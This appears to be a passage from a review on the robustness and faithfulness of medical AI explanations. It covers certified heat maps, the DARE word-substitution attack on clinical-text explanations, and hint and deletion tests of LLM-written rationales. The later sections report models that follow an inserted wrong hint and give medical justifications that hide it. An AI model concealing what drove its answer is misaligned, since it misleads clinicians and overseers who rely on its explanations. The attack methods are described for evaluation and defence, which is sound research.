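For the patient with lung opacities of density 0.50 and 0.49, the left lung is denser in 55.6% of noisy copies when $\sigma = 0.05$, so the certified radius is $0.05 \times 0.141 \approx 0.007$. The smallest change that makes the two lungs equal lowers the left density by 0.005 and raises the right by 0.005, which also has a length of about 0.007. The certificate is exact here because the boundary is flat. For a real network, the true safe distance may be larger than the certified radius.

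A program can only estimate $p$ from a sample, so it has to use a lower bound. If a pixel is important in all of 100 copies, $p$ is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius can't exceed $1.5\sigma$. Cohen and colleagues calculate that certifying a radius of $4\sigma$ would take about 100,000 copies, even if every copy gave the same result.

### Guaranteeing how many pixels stay

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, credit Levine and colleagues with the first guarantee of this kind for saliency maps. It concerns the $K$ highest-scoring pixels. Suppose that all scores lie between 0 and 1, and let $\bar{h}_{[i]}$ be the $i$-th largest after averaging over the noise. At least $i$ of the top $K$ pixels remain in the top $K$ under any perturbation of length up to $\rho$ if

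$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar{h}_{[i]}\big) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\Big) \ge \bar{h}_{[2K-i]}$$

The factor of 2 accounts for a perturbation that lowers one pixel's score while raising another's. Suppose six pixels have scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.55, 0.20 and 0.05, with $K = 3$ and $2\rho/\sigma = 0.3$. The left side lowers the second score from 0.90 to 0.84, which is still above the fourth score, 0.55, so at least two of the top three pixels stay in the top three. The third pixel isn't guaranteed to stay, because its score falls from 0.60 to 0.48, which is below 0.55. In general, the guarantee gives the minimum number of pixels that stay but not which ones they are.

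This result guarantees almost nothing for ordinary SmoothGrad. With the usual 50 noisy copies of a 224 by 224 colour image, the allowance for sampling error is so large that two scores must differ by at least 0.79 for any guarantee to apply. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which reduced the allowance for each score from 0.395 to 0.031, but the guarantees were still nearly worthless. They therefore set the highest-scoring share of each noisy map to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging. This method, Sparsified SmoothGrad, gave useful guarantees on a sample of 64 ImageNet photographs for perturbations of length up to 0.03.

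With binary maps, a pixel that is in the top 10% in at least half of the noisy copies is guaranteed to stay in the top 20% of the smoothed map, provided that the perturbation is much smaller than the noise and there are enough copies. Each binary map marks only 10% of the pixels, so at most 20% of them can be marked in at least half of the maps.

### Certifying one pixel at a time

A radiologist who knows that 70% of the highlighted pixels will stay highlighted still doesn't know whether the ones over the lesion are among them. Anani and colleagues therefore certify each pixel separately. Their program makes a binary map for each noisy copy by setting the top $K$% of pixels to 1 and the rest to 0. It certifies a pixel as important if the probability of a 1 exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and as unimportant if the probability of a 0 does. Otherwise it leaves the pixel undecided and colours it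 grey. All certified pixels share the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, which is 0.10 for the default settings of $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$. Overlaying the maps for several values of $K$, from 50% down to 5%, gives a rough ranking of the pixels.

In the two-lung example, each lung is the denser one in fewer than 75% of the noisy copies, so the program leaves both undecided. This is more useful to a clinician than a definite highlight on the left lung that could move to the right.

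But a stable pixel can also come out grey. Anani and colleagues use 100 copies per image. To be 99.9% confident that a pixel's true probability exceeds 75%, the program must get the same answer in at least 89 of them. For that confidence to cover all 50,176 pixels at once, the strictest correction requires 96. A pixel with a true probability of 80% will therefore usually come out grey. When they raised $\tau$ to 0.95, the share of certified pixels fell to zero for every method. They attribute this to the number of samples. The arithmetic is consistent with this, since even 100 matching answers out of 100 only show that the probability exceeds 0.933.

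They also claim that a certified pixel keeps its label everywhere within the radius, which is slightly too strong. Suppose a pixel is important in 80% of noisy copies. A perturbation of length 0.05 could lower this to 69%, which is still a majority but below the threshold, so the pixel would turn grey. An attacker can't turn a certified important pixel into a certified unimportant one within the radius, but might be able to turn parts of the map grey. Cohen and colleagues describe the same weakness for predictions, where an attacker can force the program to abstain.

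### What the pixel certificates showed

Anani and colleagues compared 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet networks, four of them convolutional and one a transformer. They used three measures:

- the share of pixels that the program certifies either way
- the share of certified important pixels that fall in the right quarter of a two-by-two grid of photographs, where random placement gives 25%
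- the drop in the network's confidence as the program deletes the certified important pixels

They computed each map at the input pixels and at the network's last spatial layer, enlarging that layer's coarse grid to the size of the image. At the input, RISE had the most certified pixels, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), while Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient had almost none. RISE, from the same paper as the deletion test, hides random parts of the image and scores each region by how the output changes. All the methods were more stable at the last layer, where Grad-CAM and related methods also located the right photograph well on the convolutional networks but poorly on the transformer.

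Anani and colleagues conclude that RISE and LRP offer the best balance of the three properties. RISE probably owes some of its stability to its coarse masks, which start from a grid of 6 by 6 cells. On a chest film 35 cm wide, a cell would span almost 6 cm. RISE is also slow, because one certified map takes 600,000 runs of the network (6,000 masks for each of 100 noisy copies), or about 11 minutes at the speed that Cohen and colleagues report for a ResNet-50. LRP's maps often spread far beyond the target in Siegel and colleagues' brain scans, so the method's success on photographs may not carry over to medical images.

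A high share of certified pixels can be misleading. At the last layer of the convolutional networks, plain gradients and guided backpropagation had some of the highest shares, but only because they produced almost the same grid-like pattern every time. They located the right photograph no better than chance. Deleting their certified pixels still made the network's confidence fall sharply, but Anani and colleagues suspect this is an artefact of removing pixels in a grid.

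Even a random ranking can score well. If a method ranked the pixels at random in each noisy copy, every pixel would have a 95% chance of falling outside the top 5%. Given enough copies, the program would certify every pixel as unimportant and none as important, for a score of 100%. At $K = 50\%$, the same method would score zero. For small $K$, the share of pixels certified as important is therefore more informative than the overall score.

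The test images were also favourable because they left out borderline cases, where noise may change the map more. Anani and colleagues used 100 photographs that two of the networks had classified with high confidence.

### How large is a radius of 0.32?

A certificate measures the total length of a perturbation, the square root of the sum of its squared changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing each of them by 2/255, as in Repetto and colleagues' attack, gives a length of

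$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times \frac{2}{255} \approx 3.0$$

| Perturbation of a 224 by 224 colour image | Length |
|---|---|
| Radius in Levine and colleagues' ImageNet test | 0.03 |
| Default radius of Anani and colleagues | 0.10 |
| Radius for $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$ | 0.32 |
| Rounding every value to a whole grey level (typical) | 0.44 |
| Brightening every value by one grey level | 1.52 |
| Changing every value by two grey levels | 3.04 |

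Saving an image in whole grey levels can therefore change it by more than any of these certificates cover. A radius of 0.32 allows about 6,700 of the values, or 4%, to change by one grey level. Even for a greyscale film with one value per pixel, the two-level attack has a length of 1.76, more than five times the radius.

More noise would give a larger radius, but with $p = 0.9$, a radius of 3.04 would require a $\sigma$ of about 2.4, more than twice the difference between black and white. Certifying a prediction should be easier than certifying thousands of pixels, yet Cohen and colleagues could certify the correct class at a radius of 3.0 for only 12% of ImageNet photographs. They used a $\sigma$ of 1.0, at which the smoothed network's ordinary accuracy was 44%, compared with 67% at a $\sigma$ of 0.25.

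Certificates are more useful against small local changes. A certificate with a radius of 0.32 covers changes of up to about 5 grey levels across a 10 by 10 pixel patch of a colour image. But the attacks that moved heat maps in the medical studies spread their changes over the whole image.

### Bounding the similarity of the whole map

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, draw the noise uniformly from a ball of radius $r$ instead of from a Gaussian distribution. They average the original attribution scores without making them binary, and guarantee a minimum cosine similarity between the maps before and after a perturbation of length up to $\epsilon$. The idea is that the balls around the two images overlap, and noisy copies from the overlap contribute equally to both averages. If $h(x)$ is the smoothed map, $M$ the largest size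 that an attribution can have, $V_S$ the volume of a ball and $V_U$ the volume that belongs to only one of the two balls, their bound is

$$T = \frac{\|h(x)\|_2}{\sqrt{\|h(x)\|_2^2 + M^2 V_U^2 / V_S^2}}$$

On ImageNet, the lower bounds on cosine similarity for Integrated Gradients ranged from 0.17 to 0.30. Two maps that each highlight 100 pixels equally strongly have a cosine similarity of 0.30 if they share 30 of those pixels, so even the best of these guarantees would allow 70 of the 100 highlighted pixels to move.

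Even these figures are open to doubt. In 150,528 dimensions, two balls of radius 3.5 whose centres are 0.5 apart share less than one part in $10^{100}$ of their volume. The argument relies on this overlap, which is practically absent in every ImageNet setting that Wang and Kong report, so the bound depends almost entirely on $M$.

The formula also seems to assume that the perturbation shifts the map at right angles to its original direction. If the map is $(1, 0)$ and the shift has length 0.5, a right-angle shift gives $(1, 0.5)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the original, as in the formula. A shift of the same length that is partly backwards, to $(0.75, 0.43)$, gives 0.87, which is below the formula's minimum. Unless some further condition rules out such shifts, the bound is too high. Wang and Kong tested 200,000 attacked images of handwritten digits per setting and found no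 violation, but a certificate should hold without relying on such tests.

They describe their result as the first theoretical guarantee for attributions, although Levine and colleagues had published theirs five years earlier.

### What a certified heat map leaves open

A pixel certificate applies to the smoothed binary map. If a hospital's software displays an ordinary Grad-CAM map, the guarantee doesn't cover what the clinician sees.

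The certificate also does not cover the diagnosis, which could change within the radius while the certified pixels stay in place. Zhang and colleagues treated this as a failure in their sensitivity experiment. A developer could use the same noisy copies to certify the prediction, but would then have to report the smoothed network's prediction instead of the original network's.

A certified map may be neither faithful nor clinically relevant. A program would certify the map that is red over the right lower lung on every film, and it could also certify a highlight on the metal token. A new scanner can change an image's brightness, contrast and texture far more than any of these certified radii allow, so a certificate from one hospital's films is no evidence that the maps will stay stable after a scanner upgrade.

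*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) measures something closer to faithfulness. It keeps only the features that an explanation selects, adds a few of the others back, and certifies how often the prediction stays the same. This tests whether the selected features are enough to determine the prediction, but not whether the explanation would be stable if the image changed. *Certified Circuits* (2026) applies randomised smoothing to explanations that pick out components inside a network, and guarantees that the selection is stable under edits to the dataset used to find them.

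No preprint appears to report certified heat maps for medical images. *Med-CAM* (2026) has a similar aim. It trains a second network to find the smallest region of a brain scan or retinal photograph that preserves the diagnosis when random content replaces everything else. But this robustness comes from a penalty during training, so it isn't guaranteed for a new image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still lists certifiable attribution as future work.

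Randomised smoothing needs only the maps an explanation method produces, so a developer could try it on an existing chest X-ray network. The main obstacle is the noise, which at a level of 0.15 can hide a hairline fracture, as with SmoothGrad. The developer would first have to check that the network still finds the disease in the noisy copies.

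## What changes when the model reads or writes clinical text?

An attacker can brighten a pixel in an image by two grey levels, but text is made of discrete words, so it has no equivalent small change. A language network converts each token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a program can change those numbers slightly. However, the changed list almost never corresponds to a real word that someone could type into a patient's record, so a realistic attack on text has to swap words.

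The swap must also keep the medical meaning, because an explanation should change if the patient's condition does. Replacing "hypotension" with "hypertension" changes only a few letters but reverses the finding. A general thesaurus is also a poor guide, because it may list "good" as a synonym for "positive", whereas a positive biopsy means that disease was found.

### Replacing words without changing the meaning

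In *DARE*, Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023) developed an attack on explanations that replaces words with suggestions from masked language models, which learn to fill in a blank from the surrounding words. To choose a model for each dataset, they hid the words one at a time and counted how often the model's five best guesses included the original. Clinical-Longformer, which was trained on clinical notes, included the original for 86.7% of words in hospital discharge summaries, compared with 58.0% for DistilBERT, a general model used in earlier attacks.

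The attack first ranks the words by how strongly a small change to each one affects the explanation. Starting with the highest-ranked word and skipping words like "the", it tries each substitute from the masked model. It discards substitutes that change the prediction and keeps the one that changes the explanation most. It then moves to the next word, until it has replaced a set share of the text. Trying every combination would be impractical, because a discharge summary averages 2,500 words, and with ten candidates per word there are over 300 million ways to replace just two of them.

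To score the result, Ivankay and colleagues divide the change in the explanation by the change in the text. If $A(s)$ is the attribution for text $s$, and $N(s)$ contains the altered versions with the same prediction, the score is

$$r(s) = \max_{\tilde{s} \in N(s)} \frac{d\big(A(\tilde{s}), A(s)\big)}{d_s(\tilde{s}, s)}$$

A high $r$ means the explanation is fragile. The distance $d$ is based on the cosine similarity of the two attributions, and $d_s$ is based on a model that rates how similar two medical texts are in meaning. For Integrated Gradients on cancer research abstracts, the attributions had an average cosine similarity of 0.06, and the texts had a similarity of 0.79. Taking $d$ as half of $1 - 0.06$ gives $r = 0.47 / 0.21 \approx 2.2$, which matches the published value.

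Replacing one word can change a model's explanation without changing its prediction. In a patient's review of the antidepressant Zoloft, an adversarial attack changed "better or happier" to "better or anything". The network still predicted a rating of 4 out of 10 with full confidence, but words that had counted towards the rating now counted against it, and vice versa. The cosine similarity between the explanations before and after the change was −0.32.

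That substitution is harmless, but others are not. Against a network with a defence, the attack changed "sexual dysfunction" to "nerve dysfunction" in the same review. These are different side effects, yet the similarity model scored the two texts at 0.93 out of 1. A masked language model finds words that fit the blank, and "nerve" fits. Some of the changes in the explanations may therefore be legitimate responses to a different medical history. A clinician could check a sample of the altered texts, which would take far less time than grading all the explanations.

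Ivankay and colleagues tried two defences. Adversarial training uses texts with substituted words, and FAR also penalises the network when substitutions change its Integrated Gradients explanation. They tested both on patients' drug reviews and cancer abstracts, but for discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive care records, they report results only for adversarial training. The table shows the cosine similarity between the explanations before and after the attack.

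| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug reviews, Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Drug reviews, attention | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Cancer abstracts, Integrated Gradients | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Cancer abstracts, attention | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Discharge summaries, Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.00 | no result |
| Discharge summaries, attention | 0.70 | 0.76 | no result |

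FAR worked best, and it stabilised attention even though its training used only Integrated Gradients. But on the discharge summaries, the only real hospital records tested, adversarial training did not improve the similarity of Integrated Gradients. The fragility score $r$ improved from 2.8 to 2.5 because the attack's altered texts were slightly further from the originals in meaning.

The tests may also make the defences look stronger than they are. FAR trains against the same kind of greedy search used to test it, and Ivankay and colleagues warn that a better attack could do more damage. For discharge summaries, they also add up the attributions for all the predicted diagnosis codes. If the evidence for pneumonia and heart failure swapped places, this sum would stay the same, but a clinician reviewing either code would see a different explanation.

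### When attention falls on punctuation

Attention, here the weight on each token, was fairly stable on all three datasets. But *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024) found that it often highlights punctuation and other tokens without letters or digits.

In medical coding, staff read a patient's record and choose from over 140,000 codes for diagnoses and procedures. A neural network can suggest codes, but someone still has to find the evidence for each one, and a good explanation would highlight that evidence. In one study of this task, punctuation and similar tokens made up 32.2% of the text but only 5.8% of the passages that human coders had marked as evidence.

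Edin and colleagues think this happens because the network mixes information between tokens before the final attention layer. By then, a comma may carry information from "pneumonia" two words earlier. High attention on the comma could accurately describe the last layer but not help someone looking for the evidence. Nothing in training determines which token carries this information, so that token can differ between training runs. In their tests, attention explanations did vary much more in quality between runs than gradient explanations.

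Their remedy, AttInGrad, multiplies attention by a gradient score. If $a_{ij}$ is the attention that code $j$ gives to token $i$, $X_i$ is the token's embedding and $f_j$ is the model's output for the code, the attribution is

$$u_{ij} = a_{ij}\,\Big\| X_i \odot \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial X_i} \Big\|_2$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Suppose that a comma, "pneumonia" and "fever" have attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and gradient scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2. Attention ranks the comma first. The products are 0.05, 0.24 and 0.04, so AttInGrad ranks "pneumonia" first. Filtering out punctuation explains only part of the benefit, since attention still did worse than AttInGrad after Edin and colleagues set the scores of all such tokens to zero.

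They combined the explanation methods with three kinds of robust training. One penalises large gradients, another adds worst-case noise to the embeddings, and the third, token masking, trains the network to predict the same codes with about 90% of its input hidden. For comparison, they also trained a supervised network to match its attention to evidence marked by human coders. The table shows F1 scores in percent, averaged over ten training runs. F1 measures how well the highlighted words overlap with the marked evidence.

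| | Ordinary | Gradient penalty | Worst-case noise | Token masking | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.6 | 37.7 | 35.4 | 37.0 | 42.2 |
| Input × Gradient | 31.6 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 33.1 | 32.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 31.9 | 33.1 | 31.4 | 33.4 | 32.2 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 | 41.2 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 43.0 |

The choice of explanation method mattered far more than robust training. On the ordinary network, switching from attention to AttInGrad raised F1 by 4.9 points and cut the share of codes with no highlighted evidence from 21.1% to 3.0%. Adding token masking raised F1 by another 0.4 points, which is well within the variation between runs. Token masking's 1.5-point gain with Input × Gradient is probably real, but small. Training on worst-case noise did not help with any of the four methods.

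AttInGrad with token masking nearly matched supervised attention (41.9 compared with 42.2) without needing evidence annotations, which would otherwise have to be made again for each new version of a coding system. The supervised network still did slightly better when it also used AttInGrad. Its advantage over the ordinary network was large only when attention was used to explain its predictions, so Edin and colleagues suspect that supervision mostly improves attention as an explanation method and doesn't lead the network to use better evidence.

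F1 measures plausibility here, so they also tested faithfulness by removing the highlighted words, or keeping only them, and recording how far the model's confidence fell. AttInGrad with token masking did better than supervised attention on both tests. AttInGrad did better than the gradient methods on the removal test but slightly worse on the other. None of these tests measures whether the highlighted words would stay the same under an attack like DARE's.

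### Explanations that a model writes itself

Much of the research since then has turned to large language models that write their own explanations. A hospital that uses a commercial model usually can't compute its gradients or attention. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes methods that rely on these as nearly impossible to apply, because the models have billions of parameters and are often proprietary. Researchers therefore change the model's input and observe how its output changes.

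A written explanation can be medically correct and still omit what drove the model's answer. Suppose a model diagnoses a heart attack and cites ST elevation on the patient's ECG, which is sound reasoning. But the referring doctor had written "probable heart attack" in the notes. If removing that remark changes the answer but removing the ECG doesn't, the explanation has left out the real reason for the diagnosis.

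An explanation can also report the real reason and be medically wrong. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatment in clinical trial reports with something else, in some cases a toxic substance, and gave the reports to language models. The models overwhelmingly accepted this evidence and answered confidently. An explanation that cited the altered trial would accurately report the reason for a dangerous answer. Mo and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean sticking to the supplied evidence, so a model can be too faithful in their sense.

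### Editing the facts of a case

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, test whether the facts that an explanation cites are the ones that affect the answer. A second language model lists the concepts in a case, such as the patient's age or vital signs, and rewrites the case with one concept removed. The model under test then answers each version 50 times. For a case $x$ and a concept $C$, the causal effect is the divergence between the answers $Y$ with and without the concept:

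$$\mathrm{CE}(x, C) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{-C})\,\|\,P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

A value of 0 means removing the concept changes nothing. If there are two possible answers and the share of runs that choose the favourite falls from 90% to 60%, the effect is about 0.31. Matton and colleagues compare each concept's effect with how often the explanations cite the concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two across a case's concepts. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and negative if the explanations tend to cite the facts that matter least. Because 50 answers give only a rough estimate, a statistical model pools information across cases, on the assumption that concepts of the same kind have effects of similar size.

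By this method, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30 on 30 patient cases from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions. The 90% intervals overlap heavily (0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude), so the ranking is uncertain, but all three scores are well below 1.

In one case, a 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice, denies being underweight and refuses fluids and meals. The question is which long-term management is best.

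| Concept | Effect on Claude's answer | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

A doctor might find nothing wrong with an explanation that cites low blood pressure and refused treatment, even though it omits the fact that had the largest effect on the answer. Claude's score for this case was −0.27, but the interval runs from −0.75 to 0.22, so this case alone is weak evidence about the model.

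A high score can also hide an important omission. Suppose three concepts have effects of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the explanations cite them in 2%, 0% and 0% of runs. The correlation is 1, although the main reason almost never appears. In a test of social bias by the same researchers, GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on one question, although its explanations hardly ever mentioned the wealth of the people described, which clearly affected its answers. The table of effects and citations is therefore more informative than the score.

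In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models to answer 150 MedQA questions and name the key clinical concepts, then deleted each concept from the question and checked whether the answer changed. In their headline result, the answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts. They conclude that the explanations often fail to name what drove the answer.

If deleting part of a clinical note leaves the model's answer unchanged, that does not prove the model ignored the deleted text. Redundant evidence is as much of a problem in text as in images. If someone deletes a patient's fever from the note, the cough and the opacity on the chest film still point to pneumonia. Matton and colleagues suggest removing several related concepts at once.

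The answers that did change are open to doubt because Bolla and colleagues also reworded each question, while trying to keep every clinical detail.

| | Answer changed after rewording | Answer changed after deleting a cited concept |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 10% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 14% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 14% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 30% | 28% |
| OpenBioLLM | 51% | 28% |

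On average, rewording changed the answer about as often (22.5%) as deleting a cited concept (25% by this table). Rewording sometimes lost clinical detail, as in one version that, as printed, mentions "distinct facial features" where the original describes a small jaw and a cleft palate. Even so, many of the changes after a deletion may have little to do with the deleted concept. In the paper's worked example, two of the three concepts that count as causal are "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism". Neither appears in the paper's summary of the case, so it is unclear what the program deleted.

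This instability might also explain their most striking result, that correct answers scored lower than incorrect ones (0.212 compared with 0.398). They suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But random variation alone would give incorrect answers a higher score, because models are usually less sure when they are wrong. If a model picks one answer in 70% of runs and another in 30%, two runs on the same text will disagree 42% of the time. If it picks one answer in 95% of runs, they will disagree less than 10% of the time. Rerunning the unedited question, and deleting concepts that the model did not cite, would show how much of the score is noise.

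Newer commercial models depended even less on the facts they cited. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Each model had to support every step of its reasoning with an exact quotation from the question. When the researchers blanked out the quotations one at a time, only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

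They also report that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, and take this as likely evidence of unfaithful explanations. This misreads the score, which compares the share of correct answers that became wrong with the share of wrong answers that became correct. GPT-5 got 92 questions right and 8 wrong. Its scores imply that removals made about 5% of the 92 wrong (roughly five questions) and corrected about a third of the 8 (fewer than three), so they harmed more answers than they improved and accuracy fell slightly.

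### Does the explanation admit to a hint?

Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by adding a known influence to the input. Afolabi and colleagues appended a hint to each question, stating that a particular wrong option was correct. If the model's answer switches to that option, the hint is almost certainly the reason, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Siegel and colleagues' constructed imaging tasks were similar in that the researchers knew where the signal was.

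| | Accuracy without a hint | Runs that chose the wrong option in the hint | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 74% | almost none |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | almost none |

This is much stronger evidence of unfaithful explanations than the deletion tests provide. GPT-5 and Gemini usually followed the hint and then gave medical reasons for the wrong answer. Claude's 51% is harder to interpret, because an explanation can also mention a hint to reject it. Claude rejected the hint in about 20 cases. Depending on how many of those explanations mentioned it, Claude's explanations mentioned between 39% and 64% of the hints it followed. A simple phrase search identified the mentions, so it may have missed subtle ones.

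The study also tried to bias the models by putting the correct answer at position B in every example before the test question. Very few answers changed to B, so this test could not show whether the explanations would mention a hint that had influenced the answer.

*MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 1,804 medical questions with subtler hints, such as a user's suggestion, a supposed clinical guideline or highlighting on one option. Each of the seven kinds of hint pointed to two different options, which made about 27,000 inputs. Every model showed a trade-off between accuracy and safety, which combines resistance to hints with honesty about them.

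Their formula for honesty, as printed, is the share of all runs in which the model follows a hint and admits it, so a model can score higher by following more hints. A model that follows 20% of hints and admits every one scores 0.20, while a model that follows 80% and admits only half scores 0.40. A model that never follows a hint scores zero. Dividing by the share of hints followed would correct this, but a model that never followed a hint would then have no score.

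Even a perfect result would cover only the hints in the test. A model's explanations might include every user suggestion it followed but still omit the effect of a patient's ethnicity on its answer. Developers could test for this omission by changing the patient's ethnicity and checking both the answer and the explanation, as Matton and colleagues do with other facts.

### Checking the claims

Other programs check whether an explanation is true. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes a system called FAITH, which compares the claims in a model's response with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as linked terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Clinicians marked the most incorrect claim in justifications they had already rated as flawed, and the paper compared their choices with FAITH's. The comparison suggests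 that FAITH's verdicts could reflect current medical consensus.

A program can also check claims about the patient against the record. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which automated verification of single statements agreed with clinicians 93.2% of the time. The highest agreement between any two clinicians was 88.5%.

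Both kinds of check can catch an invented laboratory value or an outdated recommendation. They would miss the explanation that cites the ECG when the answer came from the doctor's remark, because the ECG does show ST elevation, which is a sign of a heart attack.

### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly have one language model grade the output of another. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 134 medical studies of this approach and found moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, though it varied with the task, the grading instructions and the model.

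LLM judges do best on narrow tasks with explicit criteria. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford et al., 2025), a model graded summaries of patient records on a validated scale. Its agreement with experts (intraclass correlation) was 0.818 out of 1, and it took 22 seconds per summary instead of 10 minutes. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories and agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time. The review *Artificial Authority* notes that adding example gradings to the prompt made some judges worse.

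LLM judges agree less with physicians on questions of diagnosis and safety. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), which covers 49 studies, reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks and 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning. Physicians' agreement with each other on complex reasoning was only slightly higher (0.57 to 0.73), so the judges' lower agreement is partly due to the lack of a settled answer to match.

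High agreement can also be misleading. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a judge that reached 0.89 raw agreement with human annotators on whether answers to medical questions were missing content. If nine in ten answers are complete, a judge that calls every answer complete would score 0.90.

This problem occurred when Pakull and colleagues tested six open-weight models as judges of German clinical texts against ratings from clinical experts. One task was to find clinically harmful errors in letters to cancer patients. Typical agreement with the experts was high, at about 0.84 after correction for chance. But the share of errors caught ranged from 13% for MedGemma, a model specialised in medicine, to 90% for the judge with the lowest agreement (0.52). A hospital that chose its judge by agreement would therefore have rejected the one that caught the most errors.

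The judges were also biased when comparing two discharge summaries. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed between 17% and 34% of their verdicts, and these reversals favoured model-written summaries over human-written ones. Replacing the experts with a judge would have changed the winner in 41.7% of comparisons. Pakull and colleagues conclude that such judges are not a safe substitute for experts on German clinical texts.

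These studies mostly had judges grade summaries, letters and answers, so they are only indirect evidence of how well judges grade explanations. A judge that reads only the case and the explanation can assess whether the reasons are medically sound, but not whether the model used them to reach its answer. A radiologist reviewing a heat map has the same limitation.

A judge can still help with a test that edits the case or adds a hint. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used judges for narrow tasks, such as deciding whether a model had echoed a clinician's opinion. Each had a precision of at least 0.95 and a recall of at least 0.96, although only one clinician checked them. Deciding whether an explanation mentions a hint is a similar task. A hospital could add a wrong opinion from a fictional colleague to a few hundred test cases, record how often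 the diagnosis changes to match it, and use a judge to count how many explanations mention the colleague.

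## What still stands between these methods and clinical use?

Few developers of clinical AI run the tests that researchers have designed for explanations. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* (Bhati, Nahata and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies, only four of which measured the quality of their explanations. All four introduced or compared explanation methods. The studies that only applied a method to a clinical problem mostly judged the explanation maps by eye.

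*Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies. Eight evaluated their explanations quantitatively and another six compared them with annotated regions, but none formally tested faithfulness. However, 56 of the 61 checked in some way whether the explanation fell on sensible anatomy, usually by eye. A dentist who sees a heat map over the right tooth in a published paper may assume that somebody has tested the explanation, when they have only checked its plausibility.

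### From benchmark images to hospital scans

Benchmarks often use small, standardised images. If software shrinks a chest film 35 cm wide to 224 pixels across, each pixel spans about 1.6 mm, so a hairline fracture may disappear before any explanation method runs. Good results on such images are weak evidence that a method can handle fine detail.

Full-size films also make stability harder to guarantee. Changing every pixel of a greyscale film by two grey levels gives a perturbation of length 1.76 at 224 by 224 pixels and 17.6 at 2,240 by 2,240. The larger perturbation is 55 times a certified radius of 0.32.

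Three-dimensional scans have a different resolution problem. Bhati and colleagues give the example of a scan with 128 voxels per side, which a typical network reduces to an 8 by 8 by 8 grid before Grad-CAM produces its map. If each voxel is 1 mm wide, each grid cell covers about 4.1 cm³. A spherical lesion 5 mm across occupies 0.065 cm³, about one-sixtieth of a cell.

Occlusion can produce finer maps, but they take much longer. Covering the same scan with cubes 8 voxels wide requires 4,096 runs of the network. At a tenth of a second per run, one map takes about seven minutes, and estimating its maximum sensitivity from 50 nearby scans takes almost six hours.

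The clinician may not see the whole explanation map. In Bhati and colleagues' review, 30 studies used networks that processed whole volumes, and 29 of them presented the explanation as two-dimensional views. If the network relied on a spot in slice 40 and the software shows only slice 60, the clinician has no way to know that the spot mattered.

### Testing a product from the outside

A hospital that buys a finished product usually can't randomise its weights, retrain it or compute its gradients. If the software accepts altered films, the hospital can still cover part of a film and resubmit it. A deletion test with 100 steps per film would require 50,000 submissions for 500 films, which could be expensive if the vendor charges for each one. A smaller test submits each film three times: unaltered, with the highlighted region covered, and with a random region of the same size covered. That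 takes 1,500 submissions and would show whether covering the highlighted regions changes the output more than covering random ones.

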